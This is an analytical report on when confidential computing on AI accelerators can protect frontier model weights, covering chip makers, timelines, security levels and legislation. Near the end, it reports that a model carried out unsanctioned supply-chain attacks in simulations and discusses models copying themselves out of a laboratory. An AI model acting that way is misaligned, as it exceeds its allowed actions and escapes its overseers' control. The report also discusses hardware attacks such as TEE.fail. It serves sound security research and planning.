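Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, says that TPUs have nearly 100 customers, including frontier laboratories, and that some customers can now install TPUs in their own data centres. Google will let selected customers do this with the 8tx. Whoever runs the data centre can open the servers and try an attack like TEE.fail, which worked on the generation of AMD processors that the 8tx uses. A laboratory that sends weights to someone else's 8tx would therefore still have to trust anyone with physical access to its memory modules.

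### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon protects Trainium through the host server's Nitro System, a set of Amazon-designed cards and a small hypervisor that separate customers' virtual machines from Amazon's staff. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says its operators have no way to access these virtual machines or the data customers send to an accelerator. In 2024, AWS explicitly applied this promise to Trainium and listed model weights among the data it wanted to keep from the cloud operator, according to AWSInsider (2024).

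AWS explains in an earlier description of Nitro that a virtual machine reaches its accelerator through a direct pass-through connection. This arrangement doesn't require the Trainium chip to encrypt its traffic or prove its identity. It should stop a remote administrator, but it may not stop a technician who attaches an analyser to the link between the CPU and the accelerator.

Customers can verify the software they run. A Nitro component signs measurements of the virtual machine's boot process and software, and Amazon's key service can check them before it releases a key. Amazon extended this verification to GPU and AI-accelerator machines in 2025, according to Arvind and Yap's talk at *AWS re:Invent 2025*. At the same conference, Graf and Sudhir packaged a language-model application and tied its decryption key to the expected measurements.

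Amazon's attestation is more useful for isolating a workload from the customer's own operators than from Amazon's. A laboratory can use it to keep the key from an engineer who starts an unapproved image, if the engineer can't edit the key policy. A laboratory that distrusts Amazon gains less, because Amazon makes the component that signs the attestation report and runs the hypervisor and the key service.

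### AMD's Instinct GPUs

AMD says its previous data-centre GPU, the MI355X, has secure boot, a verifiable device identity and security for the links between GPUs. These features help a customer confirm that a GPU is genuine, but they do not by themselves stop the host from accessing the GPU's memory.

The MI455X, which AMD launched on 23 July 2026, goes further. AMD says the chip supports a TEE with "Trusted I/O", has a root of trust in the silicon, and uses SPDM, the authentication protocol that NVIDIA's GPUs also use. When a virtual machine spans several GPUs, its protected area extends to all of them. Dedicated circuits can optionally encrypt traffic between GPUs with AES-256-GCM.

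AMD's Helios rack connects 72 of these GPUs, with 31 terabytes of HBM in total. In the earlier example, training a trillion-weight model took 16 terabytes of memory, not counting intermediate results, so one rack could hold the whole training state. If the protection works as AMD describes, neither the weights nor the gradients would have to leave the rack unless the laboratory wanted to use more GPUs than one rack holds.

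AMD describes what the hardware supports but does not say which software turns it on, whether customers can use it yet or whether anyone outside AMD has tested it. As with Blackwell, the software may arrive well after the chips. AMD also does not explain how it protects the Infinity Fabric link that carries data between the CPU and each GPU in a Helios rack.

### Huawei's Ascend

Huawei offers confidential computing on its Kunpeng server CPUs, whose documentation describes protected virtual machines based on Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture. Huawei does not appear to make a similar claim for its Ascend accelerators, so a protected virtual machine would have to send its weights to a chip without a documented TEE.

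Academic researchers have shown that an Ascend chip could support confidential computing. They modified the firmware of an Ascend 910A so that it decrypts the model and data only after the host has lost access to the memory involved. A hostile host might still add a task to the model, such as copying protected memory out, so the firmware also checks the list of tasks before the model starts. The prototype works with unmodified PyTorch programs, but customers can't rely on this kind of protection unless Huawei adopts something similar.

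| Accelerator | Documented protection | What outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPUs in Private AI Compute | A hardened platform that Google compares to a TEE | Hashes of the server programs, and an audit report |
| Google TPU 8tx | A TEE that extends from an AMD CPU to the TPU | Little so far |
| Amazon Trainium | Isolation by the host | Measurements of the customer's software, signed by an Amazon component |
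| AMD MI355X | Secure boot, device identity and link security | The GPU's identity |
| AMD MI455X | A TEE on the GPU, with optional encryption between GPUs | The design supports attestation, but AMD reports no outside tests |
| Huawei Ascend | No apparent public claim | Nothing |

### Confidential GPUs for rent

The large clouds mostly offer confidential computing on NVIDIA's GPUs. Google Cloud began previewing confidential virtual machines with H100s in October 2024 (Lugani and Porter, 2024, *Expanded Confidential Computing portfolio and introducing Confidential Accelerators for AI workloads*). The machine in Mozilla's speed tests had one H100. Microsoft Azure also rents out confidential H100s, like the one used in *Confidential LLM Inference*. Customers whose models don't fit on one H100 need something like Corvex's eight-GPU B200 servers.

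In June 2026, Google announced a preview of a second option: confidential machines with the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU, in every region where it rents out the ordinary version (Lugani and Narjala, 2026). *Verifiable, private AI*, the announcement, does not give a maximum number of GPUs per machine. It lists AMD's SEV as the CPU protection but does not specify SEV-SNP, the later version that also guards against a host that alters or rearranges the virtual machine's memory. Google offers machines with either version, so a developer with valuable weights should check which one a machine uses.

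Lugani and Narjala also announced that H100s were generally available in Confidential Space, a Google service that lets several companies combine data without showing it to one another or to Google. Customers can have Intel's attestation service check the machine before they release a key, which removes one of the points where they would otherwise have to trust Google.

### Private AI services

Apple, Google and Meta each run a service that is meant to answer users' requests without letting the company read them.

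Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on servers with its own chips. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* rules out any privileged interface that would let its staff bypass the protection, even during a serious outage. In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, where it runs on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, Intel CPUs with TDX and Google's Titan chip. The servers with Apple's chips remain in use. InfoQ (2026) reports that the companies have not disclosed the new service's capacity or locations.

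Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes several additions to ordinary confidential computing:

- Apple does not rely on confidential computing alone to stop an attacker with privileged access to the host. It therefore counts the host's operating system and firmware as part of the trusted computing base and makes them open to inspection.
- A public-style ledger, to which Apple can add entries but not rewrite them, records all the Google hardware in the service.
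- If a compromised component could leak users' data, at least two roots of trust from different vendors must vouch for its software.
- A separate confidential virtual machine, with no outside inputs, holds the attested keys.

The hardware ledger and the second root of trust are good defenses against TEE.fail. Even if an attacker stole an Intel key, their server would not be in the ledger, and the other vendor's chip would not confirm the false report.

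Apple promises to publish every program that Private Cloud Compute runs and to give researchers access to live machines in a special research mode. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says that the host software is also open source. Apple also commissioned an independent audit of the system that sets up the servers. This openness has already exposed at least one flaw, a path-traversal bug (CVE-2026-20685) that can let an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. A researcher at the security company Sentry earned $150,000 for finding it (*Beyond Prompt Injection*, Sentry, 2026).

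Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025. AMD SEV-SNP machines receive the requests, and a hardened TPU platform runs Gemini. Google publishes a hash of each server program before the program handles traffic. At launch, outsiders could not inspect the attestation evidence, though Google planned to allow this later.

NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing the service and examined the TPU platform but not the AMD one. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the review found a timing side channel in the relay that hides users' IP addresses, and that Google rated the flaw as low risk. The flaw threatens users' anonymity but has no obvious bearing on model weights.

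Meta's Private Processing does a similar job for WhatsApp, using attestation and a public log of approved software. NCC Group's list of public reports also includes a review of WhatsApp's message-summary service.

### Protecting weights is a different problem

These services protect the user's data from the company that runs the model. The user's device checks the server and then sends a prompt. To protect weights, a laboratory has to keep its model from the cloud operator, from intruders and from its own staff, and its key server does the checking. The same hardware can do both jobs, but some of the surrounding design is useful for only one of them. Apple's service shows where they differ:

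| Part of Apple's design | Does it carry over to weights? |
|---|---|
| Isolation by TDX and NVIDIA's GPUs | Yes. It hides prompts and weights alike from the host |
| Hardware ledger and two roots of trust | Yes. The key server can refuse an unlisted machine or a report with only one vendor's support |
| No privileged access to running servers | Yes. It stops staff from copying the weights out of memory |
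| Published programs | Partly. Outsiders might spot code that leaks weights, but a laboratory may want to keep its serving code secret |
| Apple alone approves the software | Partly. It excludes Google, but not an Apple insider who can get a program approved |
| Deleting data after each request | No. The weights stay in memory for as long as the model is in service |
| Hiding which server handles which user | No. Every copy of the model is equally valuable |

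Weights are harder to protect because of the differences in the last two rows. An intruder who breaks into one of Apple's servers for an hour may see the prompts that pass through it in that time, but can't choose whose prompts they are. If the server holds a whole model, the intruder can take everything the laboratory wanted to protect.

Google's Private AI Compute originally discarded user data at the end of each session. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* introduced memory that persists on the server. The service now also has to protect some user data over long periods, which makes the task slightly more like protecting model weights.

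By default, one of Google's controls stops data from leaving the protected machines through logs, monitoring tools or core dumps, which are copies of a program's memory saved after a crash. This would directly help protect weights, because a core dump from a serving program could contain them. It would also obstruct the engineer in the earlier example who hid pieces of the weights in performance records, unless that engineer could get an exception.

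### What the laboratories have disclosed

Google comes closest to saying that a frontier laboratory runs its production weights under confidential computing. The November 2025 description of Private AI Compute, issued by Google DeepMind and two other Google divisions, says the service runs the latest Gemini models on the hardened TPU platform. The stated purpose is to protect users' data, and the description covers only the copies of Gemini that serve Private AI Compute, not training or the copies behind Google's other products. If those other copies have weaker protection, a thief would target them instead.

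Apple's new service is a clearer case of production weights on another company's machines. NVIDIA confirms that Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode serve Apple's models, which Apple and Google built together using Gemini technology. The companies again present the protection as a benefit for users. Keeping the weights from Google was probably not the main aim, since Google helped make them.

It is unclear whether the other leading laboratories run production weights under confidential computing. Anthropic and Pattern Labs set out principles for a system that could protect weights, but did not say that Anthropic uses one. OpenAI's 2024 proposals described what it wanted from future hardware. Meta's Private Processing concerns WhatsApp users' messages. None of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta or xAI appears to have publicly confirmed using confidential computing for production weights, but this is only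 weak evidence that they don't, because a laboratory may prefer not to tell attackers which of its servers have it.

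## When the protection could be relied on at frontier scale

A laboratory relies on confidential computing when it gives up another safeguard because of it, for example by putting valuable weights on machines whose operator it does not trust. Whether that is wise depends on the attacker, the workload and the scale. An eight-GPU Blackwell server with up-to-date firmware should already protect weights from a cloud administrator who never physically touches the machine. It offers little protection against a state that can plant a device on its memory modules. No released product protects a 10,000-GPU training run at full speed.

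*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, puts OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, and Anthropic's at a million or more. A laboratory can protect its most valuable model without protecting its whole fleet of chips, by keeping the model on a protected part that is large enough to serve or train it.

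### Six stages of maturity

A security feature is ready for a laboratory to rely on only after it has passed through several stages:

1. Announced: the maker says the feature will exist.
2. Shipped in silicon: customers have chips with the necessary circuits.
3. Supported in released software: customers can turn the feature on in production.
4. Available at scale: a customer can get thousands of protected accelerators and attest them all.
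5. Independently tested: outside researchers have tried to break the protection and published the results.
6. Shown to resist the named attacker: testers with that attacker's skills, access and budget have tried and failed.

| Stage | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 2022 | March 2024 | January 2026 |
| Shipped in silicon | By October 2022 | Late 2024 | Autumn 2026 |
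| Supported in released software | One GPU in February 2024; eight in 2025, with plaintext NVLink | One GPU in August 2025; eight by March 2026 | No rack-wide release confirmed by early December 2026 |
| Available at scale | Clouds rent out single GPUs; no public example of thousands together | Possibly since June 2026, in Apple's service, whose size is secret | No |
| Independently tested | 2025 | Speed only, mostly by vendors | No |
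| Shown to resist a state with physical access | No | No | No |

Software to protect a single GPU came about 16 months after the first Hopper chips shipped and about eight months after the first Blackwell chips, if those shipped in December 2024. For eight GPUs, the lag fell from at least 27 months with Hopper to about 15 with Blackwell. The main independent study of Hopper's security appeared between 11 and 22 months after the general software release, and Blackwell has no comparable study yet.

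If Vera Rubin follows Blackwell's pattern, customers will be able to turn on its rack-wide protection between June 2027 and January 2028, counting from the first cloud availability in October 2026. Two generations are too few for a confident forecast. The software could come sooner, because NVIDIA is now on its third generation of confidential computing. It could also come later, because Vera is NVIDIA's first server CPU with confidential computing, so the company can't simply reuse the Intel and AMD support that its earlier GPUs depend on.

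### How much computing power has each generation's features

Old chips stay in use for years, so even finished software reaches only part of a fleet. Epoch AI estimates sales in H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its computing power relative to an H100. Adding up its quarterly estimates gives these totals, mostly to late October 2025:

| Chips | H100-equivalents sold | Share |
|---|---|---|
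| NVIDIA Ampere | 0.32 million | 2% |
| NVIDIA Hopper | 4.65 million | 26% |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | 6.41 million | 35% |
| Other makers | 6.70 million | 37% |
| Total | 18.1 million | 100% |

The same data give a total of 12.6 million in mid-2025. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity then grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, which implies about 33 million by mid-2026. NVIDIA had sold few Hoppers since the previous autumn, so Hopper's share would have fallen to about 14% (4.65 million of 33 million).

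Estimating Blackwell's share also requires assuming that NVIDIA still had 60% of all capacity, which would mean it had sold 19.8 million H100-equivalents. Subtracting Hopper and Ampere leaves 14.8 million for Blackwell, or 45% of all capacity. Vera Rubin's share was zero because, according to Epoch AI, NVIDIA had not recognised any Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

Blackwell makes up 45% of the world's AI computing power, but much of that can't be fully protected. Epoch AI's *Methodology* calls the NVL72 rack the "overwhelmingly popular" form of Blackwell, and those racks use Grace CPUs, for which NVIDIA has documented no full trusted execution environment. If 80% of Blackwell's capacity is in Grace systems, Blackwells whose hosts could support complete protection make up only about 9% of the world's AI computing power. If 90% is, they make up 4.5%. Another 14% is Hopper, which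 leaves traffic between GPUs unencrypted. So in mid-2026, more than three-quarters of capacity could not use NVIDIA's confidential computing at all, though some of it had protection from Google or Amazon.

Laboratories use different mixes of chips. OpenAI predominantly uses NVIDIA's, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so when it could rely on confidential computing depends largely on NVIDIA's schedule. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Amazon's Trainium2 in one Indiana campus, possibly close to half its total. It would need a lot of other hardware to keep a leading model off Trainium.

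Older chips' share of capacity falls mainly because total capacity grows so quickly. If the total grows 2.6 times again by mid-2027, to about 86 million H100-equivalents, Hopper's share will fall to 5% even if nobody retires any Hopper chips. Blackwell reached 35% of all capacity sold within about a year of its first shipments. At the same pace, Vera Rubin would reach about a third of capacity sold by autumn 2027. Chips take one or two quarters to go from sale to operation, so Vera Rubin would reach about a third of working capacity in early to mid-2028.

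Existing machines will stay in use long after that. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that older GPU generations have been used to train frontier models for roughly four years. In December 2025, it counted 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters as using mainly Hopper chips. A Grace–Blackwell rack bought in 2026 could therefore still be training frontier models in 2030. Its owner could reserve it for less valuable models, but would be strongly tempted to use it for the most valuable one whenever protected capacity ran short.

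### Why experts disagree about the date

RAND said in 2024 that if AI advanced rapidly over the following years, securing model weights sufficiently would require investment to start immediately. Its benchmarks for SL4 and above include confidential computing.

Reaching SL5 would take much longer than adopting one product. A forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, estimates that it could take five years of research and development, and puts most laboratories at SL2 or SL3. Five years from RAND's report would be 2029. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, later proposed a national effort to reach SL5. A government-backed effort makes most sense if companies would otherwise reach SL5 too late.

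The SL5 Task Force, whose draft standard calls for tamper protection around accelerators, aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. It wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, but does not expect them to run at that level all the time. A laboratory must therefore prepare in advance the buildings, hardware and staff that it could not obtain in six months.

Thiergart and colleagues consider hardware one of the slowest parts of securing model weights. Security features take years to develop, so laboratories have to negotiate with chip makers before a chip's architecture is fixed. They count Blackwell's dependence on the CPU and the exclusion of physical attacks from its threat model as gaps. They also want laboratories to test a sample of accelerators on delivery, to confirm that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip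 rejects unsigned firmware. Publishing the results would supply some of the independent testing that Blackwell lacks.

In the draft, the accelerator is one of several barriers. The weights sit in an enclave with no outside network connection, and hardware limits outgoing data so that a thief who got past everything else still could not extract a whole model in a useful time. A laboratory could therefore reach SL5 before confidential computing alone can withstand an attack by a state.

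Anthropic and Pattern Labs are more optimistic about what engineers can do with existing technology, at least for inference. Apple's service on Blackwell GPUs is some evidence that such a system can work in production, although it is designed mainly to protect prompts.

The pessimists, who include some of the experts RAND interviewed, have their strongest evidence in TEE.fail, which defeated attestation with cheap equipment.

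Optimists and pessimists differ mainly on whether an attacker can get hold of a machine that the key server will accept. Better software will not help much against an attacker who can, but otherwise the remaining problems are mostly software flaws, which vendors can find and patch.

A list of approved devices narrows this disagreement, because a state then has to gain access to one of the laboratory's own machines or tamper with one before delivery. That is much harder than buying a server, but still plausible for a state that can recruit a technician or intercept a shipment.

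### Hardware dates beside AI forecasts

Thiergart and colleagues designed SL5 mainly for a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, because a rival state would then have the strongest reasons to steal its model. Some forecasters expect a laboratory to reach that point before the hardware is ready.

In November 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project sharply shortened its AI timelines. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports a unanimous forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

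| Event | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI can replace the best AI researchers | 2027 | AI Futures Project's forecast |
| Software for Vera Rubin's rack-wide protection | June 2027 to January 2028 | Blackwell's lags |
| Vera Rubin reaches a third of working capacity | Early to mid-2028 | Blackwell's sales |
| Laboratories can choose to activate SL5 | 2028 or 2029 | SL5 Task Force's target |

If the forecast is right, a laboratory could have an extremely valuable model a year or two before it could activate SL5. Until then, it would have to protect the model with existing chips.

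These forecasts have moved a long way within a year, so a laboratory should not plan around any single date as if it were certain. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is AI so useful for programming that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than give it up. The AI Futures Project changed its dates only slightly in the next update, then revised them heavily in November.

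Chip makers can't adjust their schedules nearly as fast. In August 2025, NVIDIA said in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that Rubin's chips were already in fabrication and that volume production would follow in 2026. The TEE.fail attack became public two months later, probably too late for NVIDIA to redesign Vera's memory protection. Nobody has shown that the attack works on Vera, but if it does, a hardware fix will have to wait for a later chip.

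Advanced AI could shorten some of these delays, especially in writing and checking software. It would have less effect on the time needed to manufacture chips, install racks and replace a fleet.

### AI attackers and defenders

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. Testers had hardened the network and planted no way in, and both models did original security research to break in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

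The test made the attackers' job easier in some ways. The models ran with their safeguards off, the network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. The result also doesn't show that either model can break a GPU's firmware or a confidential virtual machine.

It still matters for hardware protection, because RAND's levels measure attackers by staff, time and money. At $168 a run, an SL2 attacker's budget of up to $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra. If AI gives small groups the abilities of much larger ones, an unchanged system that could once stop a $10,000 operation may no longer do so.

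AI-assisted intruders also make confidential computing more useful. If they can take over hosts easily, it matters more that a compromised host cannot read the weights. They will then attack the serving software, the CPU's firmware and NVIDIA's closed GPU firmware, so these have to withstand a more thorough search for flaws than their designers probably expected.

Attackers also improve while customers wait for the software. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cybersecurity task that models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about ninefold during a 15-month wait like Blackwell's (2^(15/4.7) ≈ 9). At AISI's previous estimate of eight months, it would grow about 3.7-fold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded the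 faster trend.

Strong attack tools don't remain exclusive to the leading laboratories for long. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability. If that gap holds, criminals could have a model with cyber ability similar to GPT-6.2 Astra's around the middle of 2027. AISI has cautioned that past gaps do not predict whether open models will match the recent jumps.

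A laboratory's own model may also be a threat. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself out of the laboratory as a separate kind of insider, although their first draft includes no measures specifically against it. Confidential computing alone would not stop such a model, just as it would not stop a human insider.

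Defenders can use the same abilities, and chip makers have an advantage because they can search their private source code, while most attackers have only the finished firmware. The British government is already testing frontier models in its cyber defence, as *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes. If NVIDIA or AMD used such models to find flaws before release, each new version could be much harder to attack.

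However, no patch can replace a chip's boot ROM or its memory-encryption circuits. AI could help designers find flaws in those parts before manufacture, but that would protect only later chips. For hardware already in data centres, AI probably helps attackers more than defenders in the parts that can't be updated, and could help either side more in the rest.

### Date ranges for inference

The ranges below assume that a laboratory wants released software, enough hardware and at least one serious outside study before it relies on the protection. They are rough estimates because they apply Hopper's and Blackwell's lags to newer systems. The dates would change if a vendor published early test results or researchers found a serious flaw.

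| Inference workload | Attacker | Possible date | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model on one eight-GPU Blackwell server | Remote intruder or cloud administrator without physical access | Early 2027 to early 2028 | Researchers study Blackwell as they did Hopper, and find no serious flaw |
| A model across Vera Rubin racks, at frontier scale | The same | Mid-2028 to late 2029 | NVIDIA releases the rack-wide software by January 2028, and outside tests follow |
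| Either | A state with physical access | 2030 to 2032 | Chip makers are already redesigning CPU memory encryption |

A laboratory can sensibly turn on protection for an eight-GPU server today as an extra layer, because it loses little if the protection fails. To rely on the protection, the laboratory would need a successful study, a current CPU with patched firmware, a list of approved devices and control of its own key server. It would also need enough of these eight-GPU servers, which may be difficult to get because most Blackwell GPUs are paired with Grace CPUs.

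The last range assumes that CPU makers started work when TEE.fail became public in October 2025, and that a new design takes three to four years to reach servers. Software would then take another eight to 15 months and outside testing about a year. There is little sign that this work has begun, since Intel and AMD both treat the attack as out of scope. If neither changes its position, this level of protection will not arrive.

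The SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 is earlier because it also relies on guarded buildings, vetted staff and limits on outgoing data. On a laboratory's own guarded site, confidential computing could by then be a useful layer of defence against a state, even if it couldn't withstand a physical attack on its own.

### Date ranges for training

Protection for training inside one Vera Rubin rack could become reliable at the same time as protection for inference, since the data would not have to leave the rack. A frontier training run needs many racks, and there is no documented way to move data between them quickly without giving the operator access to it.

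NVIDIA has promised end-to-end network encryption for Vera Rubin. If NVIDIA includes both the GPU and the network card in the protected area and releases the software by January 2028, outside tests could follow between late 2028 and late 2029. If this has to wait for the next generation, NVIDIA's annual release schedule suggests chips in autumn 2027, software by early 2029 and tests by late 2030. A reasonable estimate is therefore that a large training run could rely on the protection starting in 2029 or 2030, against an attacker without physical access. Someone would also have to show that the slowdown is acceptable on thousands of GPUs, because the published studies tested no more than eight.

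There is no sound basis for estimating when the protection could be relied on to secure weights during training against a state with physical access. That would require everything the 2030–2032 range for inference depends on, plus a protected network and some way to control research code that changes every day.

The SL5 draft also complicates training across several sites, because it forbids direct network connections between weight enclaves. It suggests that laboratories might instead exchange gradients once a day on encrypted physical media. A full set of two-byte gradients for a trillion-weight model is only two terabytes, which a courier could easily carry. But developers normally combine gradients at every step, so they would need a training method that still works well when sites exchange results once a day.

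## Who controls the schedule

No single company can decide when confidential computing will protect a frontier training run. NVIDIA comes closest, because it designs the GPUs, the links between them and the software that turns on the protection. But it also needs CPUs with their own protection, an operating system that supports the connection, and customers willing to use it.

| Decision | Who makes it | Main gap in late 2026 |
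|---|---|---|
| Accelerator features | NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon and other designers | A documented way for a confidential GPU to send data straight to a network card |
| CPU features | AMD, Intel, Arm, and companies that build Arm-based chips | Memory encryption that resists TEE.fail |
| Shared standards | PCI-SIG for PCIe, DMTF for SPDM, the Open Compute Project for firmware reviews | Few gaps in the PCIe link itself |
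| Drivers and operating systems | NVIDIA and Linux developers | Direct GPU access to a virtual machine's private memory |
| Servers and clouds | Server makers and cloud providers | Large clusters of confidential GPUs for rent |
| Adoption | AI laboratories | A public commitment to protect production weights this way |

PCI-SIG and DMTF are industry groups, so chip makers help write the standards they later have to follow. The standards for encrypting a PCIe link and admitting a device to a TEE already exist. The delay now comes from implementing them in chips, operating systems and drivers that all work together.

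### Why a missing feature waits for another chip

NVIDIA can add software features to chips already in service, as it did when a driver update let eight Blackwell GPUs share one confidential virtual machine, but it cannot add circuits to them. Rubin's chips were in fabrication by August 2025 and reached cloud customers in October 2026, so a laboratory that asked for a new circuit during those 14 months was too late for Rubin.

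The whole process can take years. Hopper did not encrypt NVLink traffic, and about 41 months passed between its first shipments and the first production use of encrypted NVLink across eight Blackwell GPUs. Grace did not support confidential virtual machines. The hardware fix came with Vera, which first shipped nearly two years after Blackwell.

The wait for a new request can be longer than a year even though NVIDIA releases chips annually. If a chip takes three years to develop and a new one ships every year, about three generations are in development at once, and a new request may fit only into the one that engineers have just started.

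Designers can sometimes avoid the wait by changing the rest of the machine instead of the accelerator. Google built its confidential TPU system by pairing an existing TPU with an AMD processor. Anthropic and Pattern Labs treat native support in the accelerator and a bridge from a CPU enclave as separate approaches. A bridge can be ready sooner, but an accelerator without its own defences has to rely on the host to isolate it.

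### Who is paying for protection

Customers with private data created the market for confidential computing before AI labs needed it to protect weights. Businesses had already adopted it on CPUs when it reached GPUs, according to elsiejang1. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes Apple's, Google's and Meta's services mainly as a way to protect users, with weight security as a second benefit. Its author thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are probably building similar services.

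This probably explains why vendors finished single-server protection first. A server can answer a private prompt without sending gradients to thousands of other GPUs. Encrypted training traffic matters mostly to a few frontier laboratories, although they place very large orders.

Those laboratories also have reasons to leave the protection off. In the earlier example, a 5% slowdown on a fleet of 100,000 GPUs cost $158 million in extra chips. Confidential mode also makes code harder to profile. Engineers notice both drawbacks every day, but nobody sees the thefts that the protection prevents. NVIDIA, which had customers like these to please, dropped NVLink encryption from Hopper for the sake of performance.

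NVIDIA is under limited pressure to deliver security features quickly. Its customers are competing for chips, so it would lose few orders by delivering a feature a year late. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report that NVIDIA asks neoclouds (newer cloud companies that rent out GPUs) for their customer lists before allocating GPUs to them. It can also take chips back if a data centre runs late.

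NVIDIA gains from selling a complete platform. Rack-wide protection on Vera Rubin depends on NVIDIA's CPUs, GPUs and NVLink switches, so a customer who wants it has to buy all of them. Competition from AMD's MI455X, which has optional encryption between GPUs, is probably NVIDIA's best commercial reason not to delay the software.

### What OpenAI asked for

The clearest public request from a laboratory is OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024), which proposed six measures. The first, trusted computing for accelerators, would let owners verify each GPU cryptographically and keep the weights encrypted until they were loaded. The Decoder lists the others as network and tenant isolation, better data-centre security, audit and compliance programmes for AI, AI for cyber defence, and resilience combined with continued security research.

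NVIDIA had released production software for confidential computing on a single H100 that February, so part of the first measure already existed. OpenAI was in effect asking for the same capability at a much larger scale.

OpenAI has since continued to ask for hardware security features. Its job notice *Hardware Platform Security Architect* describes a role that includes aligning partners' hardware with the company's trusted-computing requirements. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, called for secure execution paths in both CPUs and accelerators, according to TechRadar's *The models are really devious*. OpenAI has also designed a chip with Broadcom, called Jalapeño, and planned to first deploy it at the end of 2026. This gives OpenAI direct influence over an accelerator's features, though it does not appear to have published Jalapeño's security design.

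No leading laboratory seems to have publicly made a chip order conditional on confidential computing, though private contracts may contain such terms. OpenAI's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* names AWS, AMD, Broadcom, Cerebras, CoreWeave, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Oracle among the company's suppliers. Having this many suppliers should help OpenAI bargain, but it also gives the company more kinds of machines to secure.

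A lab can also refuse to deploy a model where protection is inadequate. In its security policy for overseas projects, OpenAI acknowledges that some advanced models may be too risky for certain deployment environments.

### What governments can do

Governments influence chip design most directly as customers. For example, the US rules on quantum-safe firmware signatures gave chip makers a reason to build them into products sold to all customers. A similar purchasing rule could require encrypted links, memory protection that resists interposers, or a published test by an outside party. Governments would have to issue the rule years before the purchase, or vendors would have no chip that meets it.

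Standards agencies can define the tests, and research agencies can fund work that vendors have little reason to do, particularly on physical attacks that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models. Security research on Blackwell would be a cheap place to start because it needs only a skilled team and a few servers, and it could produce results before any new hardware arrives.

Congress has concentrated on smuggling instead. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House version of the Chip Security Act, H.R. 3447, on 15 May 2025, with Representative Bill Foster as co-lead (FDD Action, 2026). Senator Tom Cotton sponsors the Senate version, S. 1705. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 3447 by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a Supermicro co-founder over alleged chip diversion (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After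 Super Micro Case*, 2026).

The original Senate bill gave exporters 180 days to add location verification to advanced chips, and planned stronger protections in a later phase, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The House committee's version is looser. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provisions:

- Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go to or move within a foreign country.
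- The mechanism must allow reliable checks for illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable".
- It may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the customer's site.
- It must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment".

The last condition matters most for the hardware schedule, because a law that requires only what is feasible when it passes sets no deadline for new circuits. Rehman separately objects that a smuggler can prepare for a periodic audit but not for a surprise one.

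On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach the bill and two others to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress reliably passes each year. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Scott's approval was the last one the sponsors needed. Congress had not passed the package by 4 December. The table also includes a whistleblower bill that Senator Warner's office (2026) announced and a Commerce Department rule that Faisal describes.

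| Measure | Main effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory checks for exported AI chips | Approved for the defence bill, not yet law |
| AI Overwatch Act | No sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | Approved for the defence bill, not yet law |
| MATCH Act | Tighter limits on chip-making equipment | Approved for the defence bill, not yet law |
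| Stop Stealing our Chips Act | Rewards for people who report illegal exports | Passed the Senate in May |
| Remote-access rule | Licences for large overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | In effect since 19 November; existing services have until 17 February 2027 |

None of these measures would require anyone to protect model weights. But the first could fund or speed up development of some of the technology needed to do so, because a chip that reports its location has to prove its identity.

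### How location checks work

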